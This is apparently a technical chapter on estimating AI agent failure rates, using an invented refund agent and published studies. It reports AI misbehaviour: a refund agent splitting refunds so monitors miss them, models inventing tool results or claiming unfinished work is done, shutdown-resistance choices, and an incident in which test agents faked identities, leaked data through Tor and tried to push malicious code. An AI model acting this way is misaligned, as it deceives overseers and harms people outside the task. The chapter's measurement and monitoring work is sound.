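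### Repeated attempts

A failure rate per attempt does not determine what happens when someone tries again. Suppose the agent fails 1% of attempts. If every attempt at every case has the same independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

where k is the number of attempts. But the agent would also fail 1% of attempts if one case in a hundred always failed and the rest never did. For a randomly chosen case, the chance of seeing a failure would then stay at 1%, however often someone repeated it.

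Most systems fall somewhere between these extremes. The general formula takes each case's own failure chance, pᵢ, and averages over the cases:

chance of at least one failure in k attempts = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

chance of succeeding every time = average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

The agent succeeds 100 times in a row on 37% of cases in the first example and on 99% in the second. If one case in ten fails 10% of the time and the rest never fail, the average failure rate is again 1%. But over 100 attempts the agent will almost certainly fail at least once on each of the vulnerable cases, so it succeeds 100 times in a row on 90% of cases. The shop has to run each case several times and keep each case's results separate to tell these agents apart.

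The difference matters when one person can keep trying, as a fraudster can. If 100 customers each bring a different, randomly drawn case once, the chance of at least one failure is 63% for all three agents.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found large differences of this kind between real models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent several small open models 313 requests that the models should refuse. When each model gave its most predictable response, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1.6% of the requests and Phi-4 answered 1.0%. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Qwen2.5-7B had answered 64% of them at least once, and Phi-4 had answered 27%. Some of those answers may be grading mistakes, because even a very low rate of false alarms will produce a few in 10,000 responses.

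### From test rates to field rates

Because stress tests are harder than ordinary traffic, their overall failure rate overstates the rate in use. To correct this, the shop can multiply the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of real sessions and add the results. Say the payment system responds slowly in 2% of sessions, and the agent fails 15% of those. In the other 98%, it fails 0.5%:

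0.02 × 15% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.79%

A test set with equal numbers of both kinds would have produced a failure rate of 7.75%. Over 500,000 sessions, the field rate of 0.79% comes to 3,950 failures, of which 1,500 happen while the payment system is slow. If slow responses become twice as common, the field rate rises to 1.08%.

With 1,000 tests in each condition, the estimate has a 95% margin of about 0.43 percentage points either way. Almost all of that margin comes from uncertainty in the 0.5% failure rate for ordinary conditions, because that rate applies to 98% of the traffic. If the shop runs 1,800 of its 2,000 tests in ordinary conditions and 200 with a slow payment system, the margin falls to 0.33 points. An even split is still better if the shop wants to learn how the agent fails under stress.

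Waymo uses a similar weighting to compare its cars fairly with human drivers. The human benchmark for crashes with an injury is 7.25 per million miles in San Francisco but 2.03 in Phoenix, and rates also vary within each city. Waymo therefore weights the human rates by where its cars drive. Rates also differ by time of day, but Waymo can't adjust for this because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages.

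An operator has the same limitation. The shop can weight by how often the payment system is slow, because its logs record that, but it may not know how many customers describe damage ambiguously. The shop also has to check that its tests are as severe as the conditions in use. If the tests delay every payment by a minute and real delays last five seconds, the 15% failure rate doesn't apply. Hostile inputs are hardest to weight, since their share of traffic can jump as soon as someone finds an attack that works.

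### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Weighting requires a measured failure rate for each condition, but a test of 1,000 cases may contain no example of a failure that will occur in 500,000 sessions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of a bad answer to each query, including queries the model answered well in testing. A model that answers a query well once might still answer it badly once in every thousand attempts. They use the highest estimated chances to forecast failures in a larger set of queries.

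For the refund agent, the behaviour might be telling a customer that she has 60 days to return an item when the limit is 30. The method then has five steps:

1. Draw a sample of test queries from the same population as the queries in real use.
2. Estimate p, the chance of the behaviour, for each query. Testers can sample many answers and count, or use the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer.
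3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the largest values follow a Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. So each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by roughly the same factor.

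This invented example uses two points instead of the ten. In the shop's test, the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing the mistake, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies it by 0.75.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance of the mistake on that query |
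|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the mistake about once in 50 attempts, although the shop may never have seen the mistake in a test. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that the behaviour happens at least once when the model answers every query once. If the queries have chances p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For example, if each of a month's 500,000 sessions had a one-in-a-million chance of the mistake, the chance of at least one mistake that month would be 39%.

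Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Anthropic models, using between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Most of the experiments used requests that a model should refuse. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been off by a factor in the thousands.

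A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated it 72% of the time and was less accurate on average. The shop could reasonably use the forecast to decide which queries need more testing, but a tenfold margin of error is too wide to determine whether the agent meets a limit of 1 in 100,000.

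Jones and colleagues also tried a setting closer to ordinary business use. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, such as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. In one type of question, the model had to decide whether to support a change that would temporarily shut it down. The researchers forecast the model's highest chance of choosing the unwanted answer, and were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no set of instructions in the test had pushed that chance above 50%, which is when a forecast is most needed. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

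The forecast depends on the test queries and the real ones coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same generated pool. A shop could come close by sampling test queries from its recent sessions, but the forecast would not cover new products, new groups of customers or fraudsters who change tactics after a failed attempt. The forecast is also based on only ten values, so a different sample of test queries can change it considerably.

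### Estimating a rare failure with fewer samples

The second step of that method, estimating each query's chance of failure, can take a lot of computation because rare mistakes only show up over many attempts. If an agent makes a mistake on a query once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that 500 attempts will show no mistakes. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided these repeated attempts by calculating the probability of one fixed answer, which leaves out every other way of saying the same thing.

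Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an older statistical technique for estimating rare events. They sample answers from a comparison model that makes the mistake much more often, then reduce the weight of each answer according to how much less likely the original model is to produce it:

estimated failure chance = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of sampled answers and xᵢ is one of them. The original model would produce that answer with probability p(xᵢ), and the comparison model with probability q(xᵢ). The last term, h(xᵢ), is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't.

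For example, suppose a customer mistakenly claims that kettles come with a ten-year guarantee, and the failure is that the model agrees in order to please her. The comparison model agrees in 250 of 500 sampled answers. If the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, each counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The total is 250 / 5,000, or 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives an estimated chance of failure of 1 in 10,000.

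The estimate is right on average if the comparison model can produce every answer the original can, but it may still be imprecise. One sampled answer with a far larger weight than the rest can determine most of the result. The comparison model therefore has to fail often while otherwise staying close to the original.

Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate failure chances of around 1 in 10,000. They tested the method on flattery, invented facts and requests that a model should refuse. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size they tried, and its advantage was greatest for the rarest failures.

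The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues judged accuracy against 10,000 ordinary samples per query. A failure with a chance of 1 in 10,000 would appear once on average in that many samples, and not at all 37% of the time. In their main comparison, they also left out queries with no failures in the ordinary samples, where the method would be most useful.

They also found that a query's failure chance can depend heavily on its wording. They rewrote each of 309 queries in 25 ways without trying to trick the model, and some rewrites changed the chance by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one query is therefore a poor predictor of the failure chance for another. They used 30% of the rewritten queries to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they appear to have split the rewrites at random, in which case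 nearly every original query had versions in both groups. Predicting the results for new queries would be harder, for the same reason that 20 variants of a template provide less information than 20 separate cases.

Importance sampling would be hard for the shop to use on its own. The method of Angell and colleagues requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and a business that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single answers from models that do not reason at length before replying. A refund session has several turns, so estimating its chance of failure this way would also require a realistic simulation of how customers respond to each message.

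## Finding and counting unanticipated behaviour

Stress tests cannot count behaviour that nobody thought of, such as the refund agent's split refunds. To count it, the shop needs a written list of what it expected and people who compare real sessions with the list.

### Sorting what the agent does

At release, the shop lists what it intends the agent to do and how it expects the agent to fail. An entry such as "refunds items returned within 30 days, after an identity check" is useful because a reviewer can check a session against it, whereas nearly any session would match "is helpful to customers". Known failures, such as wrong refunds and payments to strangers, go in a separate part of the list.

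Staff then log every case they find of the agent doing something the shop didn't intend, and sort the cases into three groups. Known failures are already on the list. New kinds are not on the list and need a response, as split refunds do. Harmless surprises are also not on the list but need no response, such as a reply in Portuguese to a Portuguese customer. New kinds and harmless surprises both count as unanticipated behaviour, but the shop should report them separately.

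Sorting depends on detailed records. A chat transcript of a split refund, for example, would show only that the customer was satisfied. Pan and colleagues want the log to link each task to the system's configuration, the tools it used, the permissions it checked, any human intervention and the effects outside the system.

Adding entries to the list of known behaviours can lower the next unanticipated count even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose staff log 100 cases in a month: 70 known failures, 12 split refunds and 18 harmless replies in Portuguese. The unanticipated count is 30. If the shop then adds both new behaviours to its list and the agent behaves the same way the next month, the count falls to zero. To avoid mistaking this drop for an improvement in the agent, the shop can keep the list fixed during each reporting period, state which version it used and keep counting each added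 behaviour under its own name.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which an OpenAI model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. It was new with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's researchers now track it as a known behaviour. Its rate rose from 11.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 35.2 with GPT-5.4, an increase that a count limited to unanticipated behaviour would have missed.

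Staff also need a rule for how broadly to define each kind of behaviour. A refund split into three payments could be a new kind or another case of splitting, and that choice affects the number of kinds counted. It helps to write the rule in advance and have two people sort the same cases independently.

### What each channel misses

The shop can learn of unexpected behaviour through several channels. The entries below are invented.

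| Channel | What it might reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitors | Two refunds on one order within a minute | Patterns that nobody told the monitor to look for |
| Customer reports | Refunds that are late, missing or too small | Mistakes in the customer's favour, or out of her sight |
| Human overrides | A large refund that a manager stops | Anything that never reaches a manager |
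| Random review of sessions | Any behaviour that shows in the session record | Rare behaviour, and harm that appears later |
| Incident databases | Failures at other companies | Whatever nobody published |

Automated monitors can cover every session. OpenAI runs misalignment monitoring on all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. This takes significant computing power, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A simple rule can block a clearly forbidden action, but it misses a refund split into two halves that are each allowed. Pan and colleagues describe monitors that examine a whole sequence of actions and flag steps that are ordinary individually but together don't fit the task. Monitors raise false alarms, so staff still have to confirm each flag before counting it.

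Organisations sometimes discover unanticipated behaviour through monitoring set up for another purpose. In July 2026, AISI's security team found that AI agents in a hacking test had taken action against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first alert came from general network monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. The activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Without the Tor traffic, the activity might have continued for longer.

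Human overrides are possible only when someone can step in. The most serious action in the AISI case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project, which failed because a human maintainer had to approve the change and refused. The shop's managers can't step in on split refunds because those refunds never reach them.

Random review finds fewer cases than a good monitor, but it is the only one of these channels that lets the shop estimate the total directly. If staff read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and find three split refunds, the best estimate for all 500,000 sessions is 1,500, with an exact 95% interval of about 300 to 4,400. As with rare inputs, a sample this size will usually miss behaviour that occurs only 50 times a month.

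The shop's staff already check 1,000 sessions a month for accuracy, but a reviewer who looks only at the amount would miss the splitting, because the two halves add up to the right total. Reviewers need to check separately whether the agent did anything that is not on the list.

### Replaying recorded conversations

An operator can also search for new behaviour before release by replaying recorded conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues took conversations that ChatGPT users had with earlier models and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and automated graders counted 20 known kinds. After each release, the researchers graded real conversations the same way and compared the two sets of rates. They used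 about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

They finalised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although they had improved the replay system and updated the forecasts after the model's release. This table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
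|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that false claims about tools would triple, but it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of only about three.

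OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error across several models as a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so a forecast can rank them well without being accurate about any of them. The correlation would be perfect even if every forecast were half the true rate.

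The replay forecast scored better than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 kinds of behaviour, but its average score was no better. It did best where behaviour changed most, and was closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An operator learns which kinds those are only after release, so the result for all 20 is the fairer guide. Replay compared more favourably with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. Across three releases, replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases of large change, while the difficult prompts did so in seven.

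The same graders labelled the replayed and the real conversations, so a mistake they made equally often in both would not show up in any of these comparisons.

Williams and colleagues trace their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The shop would face a similar problem. If it replays a May session in June, the order database will show that the customer has already received her refund, and the new agent will rightly refuse to pay again. Connecting an untested agent to the live payment system would be worse, because it could cause the harm the shop wants to predict.

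OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools its coding agents use. That model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. An automated judge then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions. When the imitating model had all these resources, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, the rate was 11.6%. Replayed chats also looked realistic, with GPT-5.2 labelling 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

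The search for new kinds has less evidence behind it. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran that check afterwards, and it concerns one fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They assumed that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. A kind that appears 20 times on average has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the audit could rule out new kinds more common than:

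20 / 700,000 = 2.9 per 100,000

The 0.5% is an accepted 5% risk of missing any new kind, divided across up to ten kinds. If the audit could recognise a new kind from a single case, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000, about seven times lower. If the audit sometimes overlooks a kind that appears ten times or more, even the higher limit is too low.

Replay is unlikely to catch the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

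Researchers outside the company can try a less accurate version that uses public data. OpenAI notes that governments and independent researchers also need ways to evaluate systems under realistic conditions. Williams and colleagues therefore replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. The shop has its own recent sessions, which match its customers better than either dataset.

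### Choosing the unit

The July 2026 incident at AISI shows how much a rate depends on what people count. AISI had run 122 tests of seven models on simulated networks and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope, or 0.16 per test. But those actions occurred in only 10 tests, so about 8% of tests included at least one. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which created fake identities and used them to press a software project's maintainer to accept its code.

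The test conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, and the 8% is not an estimate for the public versions of these models.

The comparison between models also depends on the unit counted, though less so. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in their 44 runs combined. Mythos 5 therefore took 8.5 times as many actions as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its share of runs with such actions was about 7 times as high.

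Even runs were not fully independent. One agent posted public instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. An exact binomial interval for 10 out of 122 runs is about 4% to 15%, but this is too narrow because it assumes the runs were independent.

If a fraudster talks the refund agent into 15 payments over three sessions, the shop could record 15 payments, three affected sessions or one underlying cause. It should count payments to add up lost money, affected sessions to calculate a rate per 500,000 sessions, and causes to decide what to repair. It can keep all three counts, as long as it uses the same one for each month when comparing monthly rates.

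AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. Because of the incident, it is now auditing past tests for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed. The shop should likewise search its old sessions whenever it adds a kind of behaviour to its list, to see whether the behaviour is new or was missed earlier.

### Rates and clustered events

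Suppose the shop records four events of a new kind in one month and nine in the next, with 500,000 sessions in each. The rate has more than doubled, from 8 to 18 per million sessions, but the counts are small. The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes events that occur independently at a steady rate:

expected count = rate × exposure

Under this model, the variance of a count equals its expected value. A month with an expected count of nine has a standard deviation of three, so counts of six or twelve would be unremarkable.

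An increase from four events in one month to nine in the next is weak evidence that the underlying rate rose. If the rate had not changed, each of the 13 events would have been equally likely to fall in either month, and the chance of at least nine falling in the second would have been 13%. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would have been 27%. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.63 to 10, so the true rate could have fallen by more than a third or risen tenfold. After a month with four events, the next month would need at least 13 to bring the two-way probability below 5%.

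The calculation changes if the two months have different numbers of sessions. If the second month were December, with 750,000 sessions, each event would have a 60% chance of falling in December even at a constant rate per session. The chance of at least nine of the 13 events falling in December would be 35%.

Real events often cluster. One fraudster may repeat a successful trick, or a faulty update may cause a week of similar errors. This makes counts vary more than they would under a Poisson model, a pattern called overdispersion. Suppose six months with equal exposure produce 2, 9, 3, 14, 4 and 4 events. The average is 6, but the variance is 21.2. The dispersion factor, φ, is the variance divided by the average, which is about 3.5 here and would be about 1 under a Poisson model. The shop should multiply its standard errors by √3.5, or about 1.9, which makes the rise from four to nine even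 less convincing.

In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week under one model than when a new model replaced it. Changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of the weekly variation.

Pan and colleagues show the effect on a conclusion about safety. They analysed 479 disengagements, which are occasions when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode, from tests on public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is not a crash. Their model assumes that each company's rate per mile rises or falls by a constant percentage each month:

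expected events in month t = exp(α + βt) × miles driven in month t

Here α sets the company's initial rate, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. A negative β means the cars disengage less often per mile over time. The intervals in this table are calculated from the published slopes and their widened standard errors.

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | φ | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
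|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further.

Waymo's rate also appears to improve, falling by 2.1% a month, or about 22% a year. Under the Poisson model, the slope is −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, which Pan and colleagues describe as weakly negative. This result is borderline, since an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side just reaches zero. But the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was also about twice what the model allows. Correcting for this multiplies the standard error by √2.03, raising it to 0.016, and the trend is then indistinguishable from no change. Pan and colleagues conclude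 that the honest response is to keep monitoring rather than report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the same correction.

Widening the margins of error allows for extra variation without explaining it. Pan and colleagues mention changes in routes and in the mix of cars as possible causes. They also note that disengagement counts depend on human judgement and leave out dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. If test drivers had grown more trusting, the rate could have fallen without any change in the cars. The shop would have the same problem if its managers began to approve large refunds without reading the requests.

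### Estimating what nobody recorded

Two channels that overlap can give an idea of how many events both of them missed. Suppose customers report 60 events in a month, an automated monitor flags 40, and staff find that 12 events appear in both records. The monitor caught 12 of the 60 reported events, or 20%. If it also caught 20% of all events, its 40 flags imply a total of:

60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two channels recorded 88 different events, so about 112 of the estimated 200 went unrecorded. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them and count the marked ones in a second catch.

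The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With eight shared events instead of 12, it would be 300, and with 16 it would be 150. A standard correction for small samples gives 191 for the original figures, with a 95% interval of about 117 to 265. If staff fail to notice that a complaint and a flag concern the same session, they will undercount the overlap and the estimate will be too high.

The calculation assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that a customer's report makes a flag from the monitor no more or less likely. In practice, both channels tend to catch blatant mistakes. Suppose the true total is 250, divided like this:

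| Events | True number | Reported by customers | Flagged by the monitor | In both records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Subtle | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| All | 250 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the method still gives 200, which is 50 too few. Separate calculations for blatant and subtle events would correctly give 100 and 150. The method can also overestimate. If customers mostly report rudeness and the monitor checks only payments, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. The estimate excludes events that neither channel could ever catch, which may include a split refund that pleases the customer and breaks no monitoring rule.

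Random review would solve the independence problem, because chance would decide which sessions the staff read. But a sample of 1,000 sessions out of 500,000 would contain only 0.4 of 200 events on average. The shop would need to review far more sessions before the overlap was large enough to use.

Another method estimates how complete the list of kinds is. Suppose staff have sorted 120 unanticipated events into kinds, and 18 of those kinds have appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next event is of a new kind at:

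18 / 120 = 15%

If one of the 120 events were removed at random, there would be a 15% chance that its kind appeared nowhere else in the record. Such an event would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 119. Someone who has seen all 120 is in nearly the same situation, so the next event has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. Over the next 20 events, the shop should expect about three new kinds.

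A falling percentage suggests that the list covers more of the agent's behaviour. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so a new model or a new group of customers can immediately make it obsolete. It also depends on how staff sort events into kinds. If they decide that eight of the 18 are variants of kinds they have seen several times, the estimate drops to 8.3%. Repeated events from one source also distort it. If a single fraudster produced 40 of the 120 events, all of the same kind, counting them as one would raise the estimate to 18 / 81, or 22%. None of these figures measures how harmful the next new kind will be.

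### Public incident counts

Databases of published incidents help the shop write its list of known failures. Pan and colleagues mention Air Canada, which ended up before a tribunal in British Columbia after its chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The shop could add "misstates the returns policy" to its list without waiting for its own agent to do it.

Such databases can't show how often AI systems fail. The number of incidents that becomes public depends on three things:

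published incidents = failure rate × exposure × share of failures that become public

Suppose a database lists 30 incidents with refund agents in one year and 90 in the next. If the use of such agents tripled and journalists became twice as likely to report a failure, the failure rate fell by half. If use and reporting stayed the same, the rate tripled. Readers cannot tell from the database alone which explanation is right. Pan and colleagues therefore use published accounts only to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

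Companies also share little information about incidents, which Rao and colleagues list among the problems that affect every type of monitoring. They also report repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor incidents. Pan and colleagues want incident registries to publish the number of systems in use and the hours worked or tool calls made. Registries could then calculate a lower limit on the failure rate, but not the true rate, because some failures may go unreported.

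## Correcting for errors in automated grading

A language model can read all 500,000 of the shop's monthly sessions, while staff check 1,000. Operators therefore often use an automated grader, a program that decides whether an output counts as a failure, to measure all three indicators. Graders make mistakes, and Rabanser and colleagues list their reliance on one as a limitation of their safety scores.

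The grader's error rates follow from its sensitivity, which is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable sessions that it passes. If the shop's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, it misses one failure in five and wrongly flags one acceptable session in a hundred.

### From flags to failures

The flagged sessions are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

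flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of sessions, the true rate is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.79, or about 1.3%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

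The raw flagged rate can err in either direction. With the shop's grader, it is too high when fewer than 4.8% of sessions fail and too low when more do. The grader therefore makes the agent look worse than it is in ordinary traffic, but in a stress test that the agent fails 20% of the time, it would flag only 16.8% of sessions.

The raw flagged rate also understates changes. If the true failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the flagged rate rises from 1.8% to 2.6%, an increase of less than 50%.

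### Why rare failures are harder

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, or 500 of the month's 500,000 sessions. The grader flags 400 of these failures, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the 499,500 acceptable sessions, or 4,995. Only about 7% of the sessions it flags are actual failures.

The correction still works on average, but a small error in the assumed specificity now changes the estimate by more than the failure rate itself. The grader flags 1.08% of sessions, and if the shop assumes a specificity of 98.9% when the true value is 99%, the formula gives a slightly negative failure rate.

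Having people check every flag avoids this problem. If staff confirm 400 of the 5,395 flags, false alarms no longer affect the calculation, and dividing 400 by the sensitivity of 80% gives 500 failures. The shop would want to read the flags anyway, because paying a stranger is a serious failure.

### Estimating the grader's error rates

To learn the two error rates, the shop needs sessions that both the grader and a person have judged. Suppose staff check 1,200 random sessions without seeing the grader's verdicts. They find 15 failures, of which the grader flagged 12, and 1,185 acceptable sessions, of which it also flagged 12. The grader therefore caught 80% of the failures and correctly passed about 99% of the acceptable sessions. If staff read only flagged sessions, they would learn how many flags were correct, but not how many failures the grader missed.

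The exact binomial 95% interval is 52% to 96% for sensitivity and about 98.2% to 99.5% for specificity. With 2% of sessions flagged, the corrected failure rate ranges from 1.1% to 2.0% as sensitivity varies across its interval, and from about 0.3% to 1.9% as specificity varies, even though the specificity interval is far narrower.

Lee and colleagues combine these uncertainties in one standard error. With r for the true failure rate, f for the flagged rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, it is:

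√[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here n is the number of sessions the grader reads, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable and failed sessions in the human-checked sample. For the shop, the 95% margin is 0.78 percentage points either side of 1.3%. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity term. Treating both error rates as exact would give a margin of 0.05 points. Lee and colleagues' full interval also adjusts the counts slightly to work better in small samples.

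Running the grader on more sessions would barely help, because the first term is already tiny. The shop would do better to ignore the grader here and use only the staff's 1,200 verdicts, which estimate the failure rate to within 0.63 points.

When failures are rare, an automated grader often does worse than human verdicts alone. By Lee and colleagues' formula, this is true even of a grader with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity when the failure rate is below about 1%. They also tested seven language models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to do better than human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the fairly small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

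### Combining many flags with few labels

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for combining a small set of trusted measurements with a machine-learning system's predictions, without assuming anything about how accurate those predictions are. Applied to grading, the method measures how far the grader's average is off in the human-checked sample and subtracts that error from the grader's average over all sessions.

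Suppose in another month, staff check 1,200 random sessions and find failures in 1.5% of them. The grader flags 2.5% of the same sessions, so it overstates the rate by 1 percentage point. Subtracting that point from the 2% it flags across the whole month gives an estimate of 1%. This is lower than the staff's figure because the sample had a higher share of flagged sessions than the whole month, and so probably a higher share of failures.

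A poor grader can make this adjustment too strong. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method can give wider intervals than human labels alone, and adds a weight, λ, that the data determine:

estimate = failure rate in the checked sample + λ × (flagged rate in all sessions − flagged rate in the checked sample)

The original method sets λ to 1, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. In the example, a λ of 0.5 gives 1.5% + 0.5 × (2% − 2.5%) = 1.25%.

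Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula. Their variance formulas give these 95% margins for the shop, with 1,200 human labels and a true failure rate of 1.3%. The margins are approximate because the sample contains only about 15 failures.

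| Method | Grader with 99% specificity | Grader with 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.63 points | ±0.63 points |
| Correction formula | ±0.78 points | ±0.39 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.63 points | ±0.34 points |
| The same, with the best λ | ±0.49 points | ±0.33 points |

With the shop's existing grader, the weighted method helps about as much as 800 extra human labels would. Cutting false alarms to one in a thousand would help far more.

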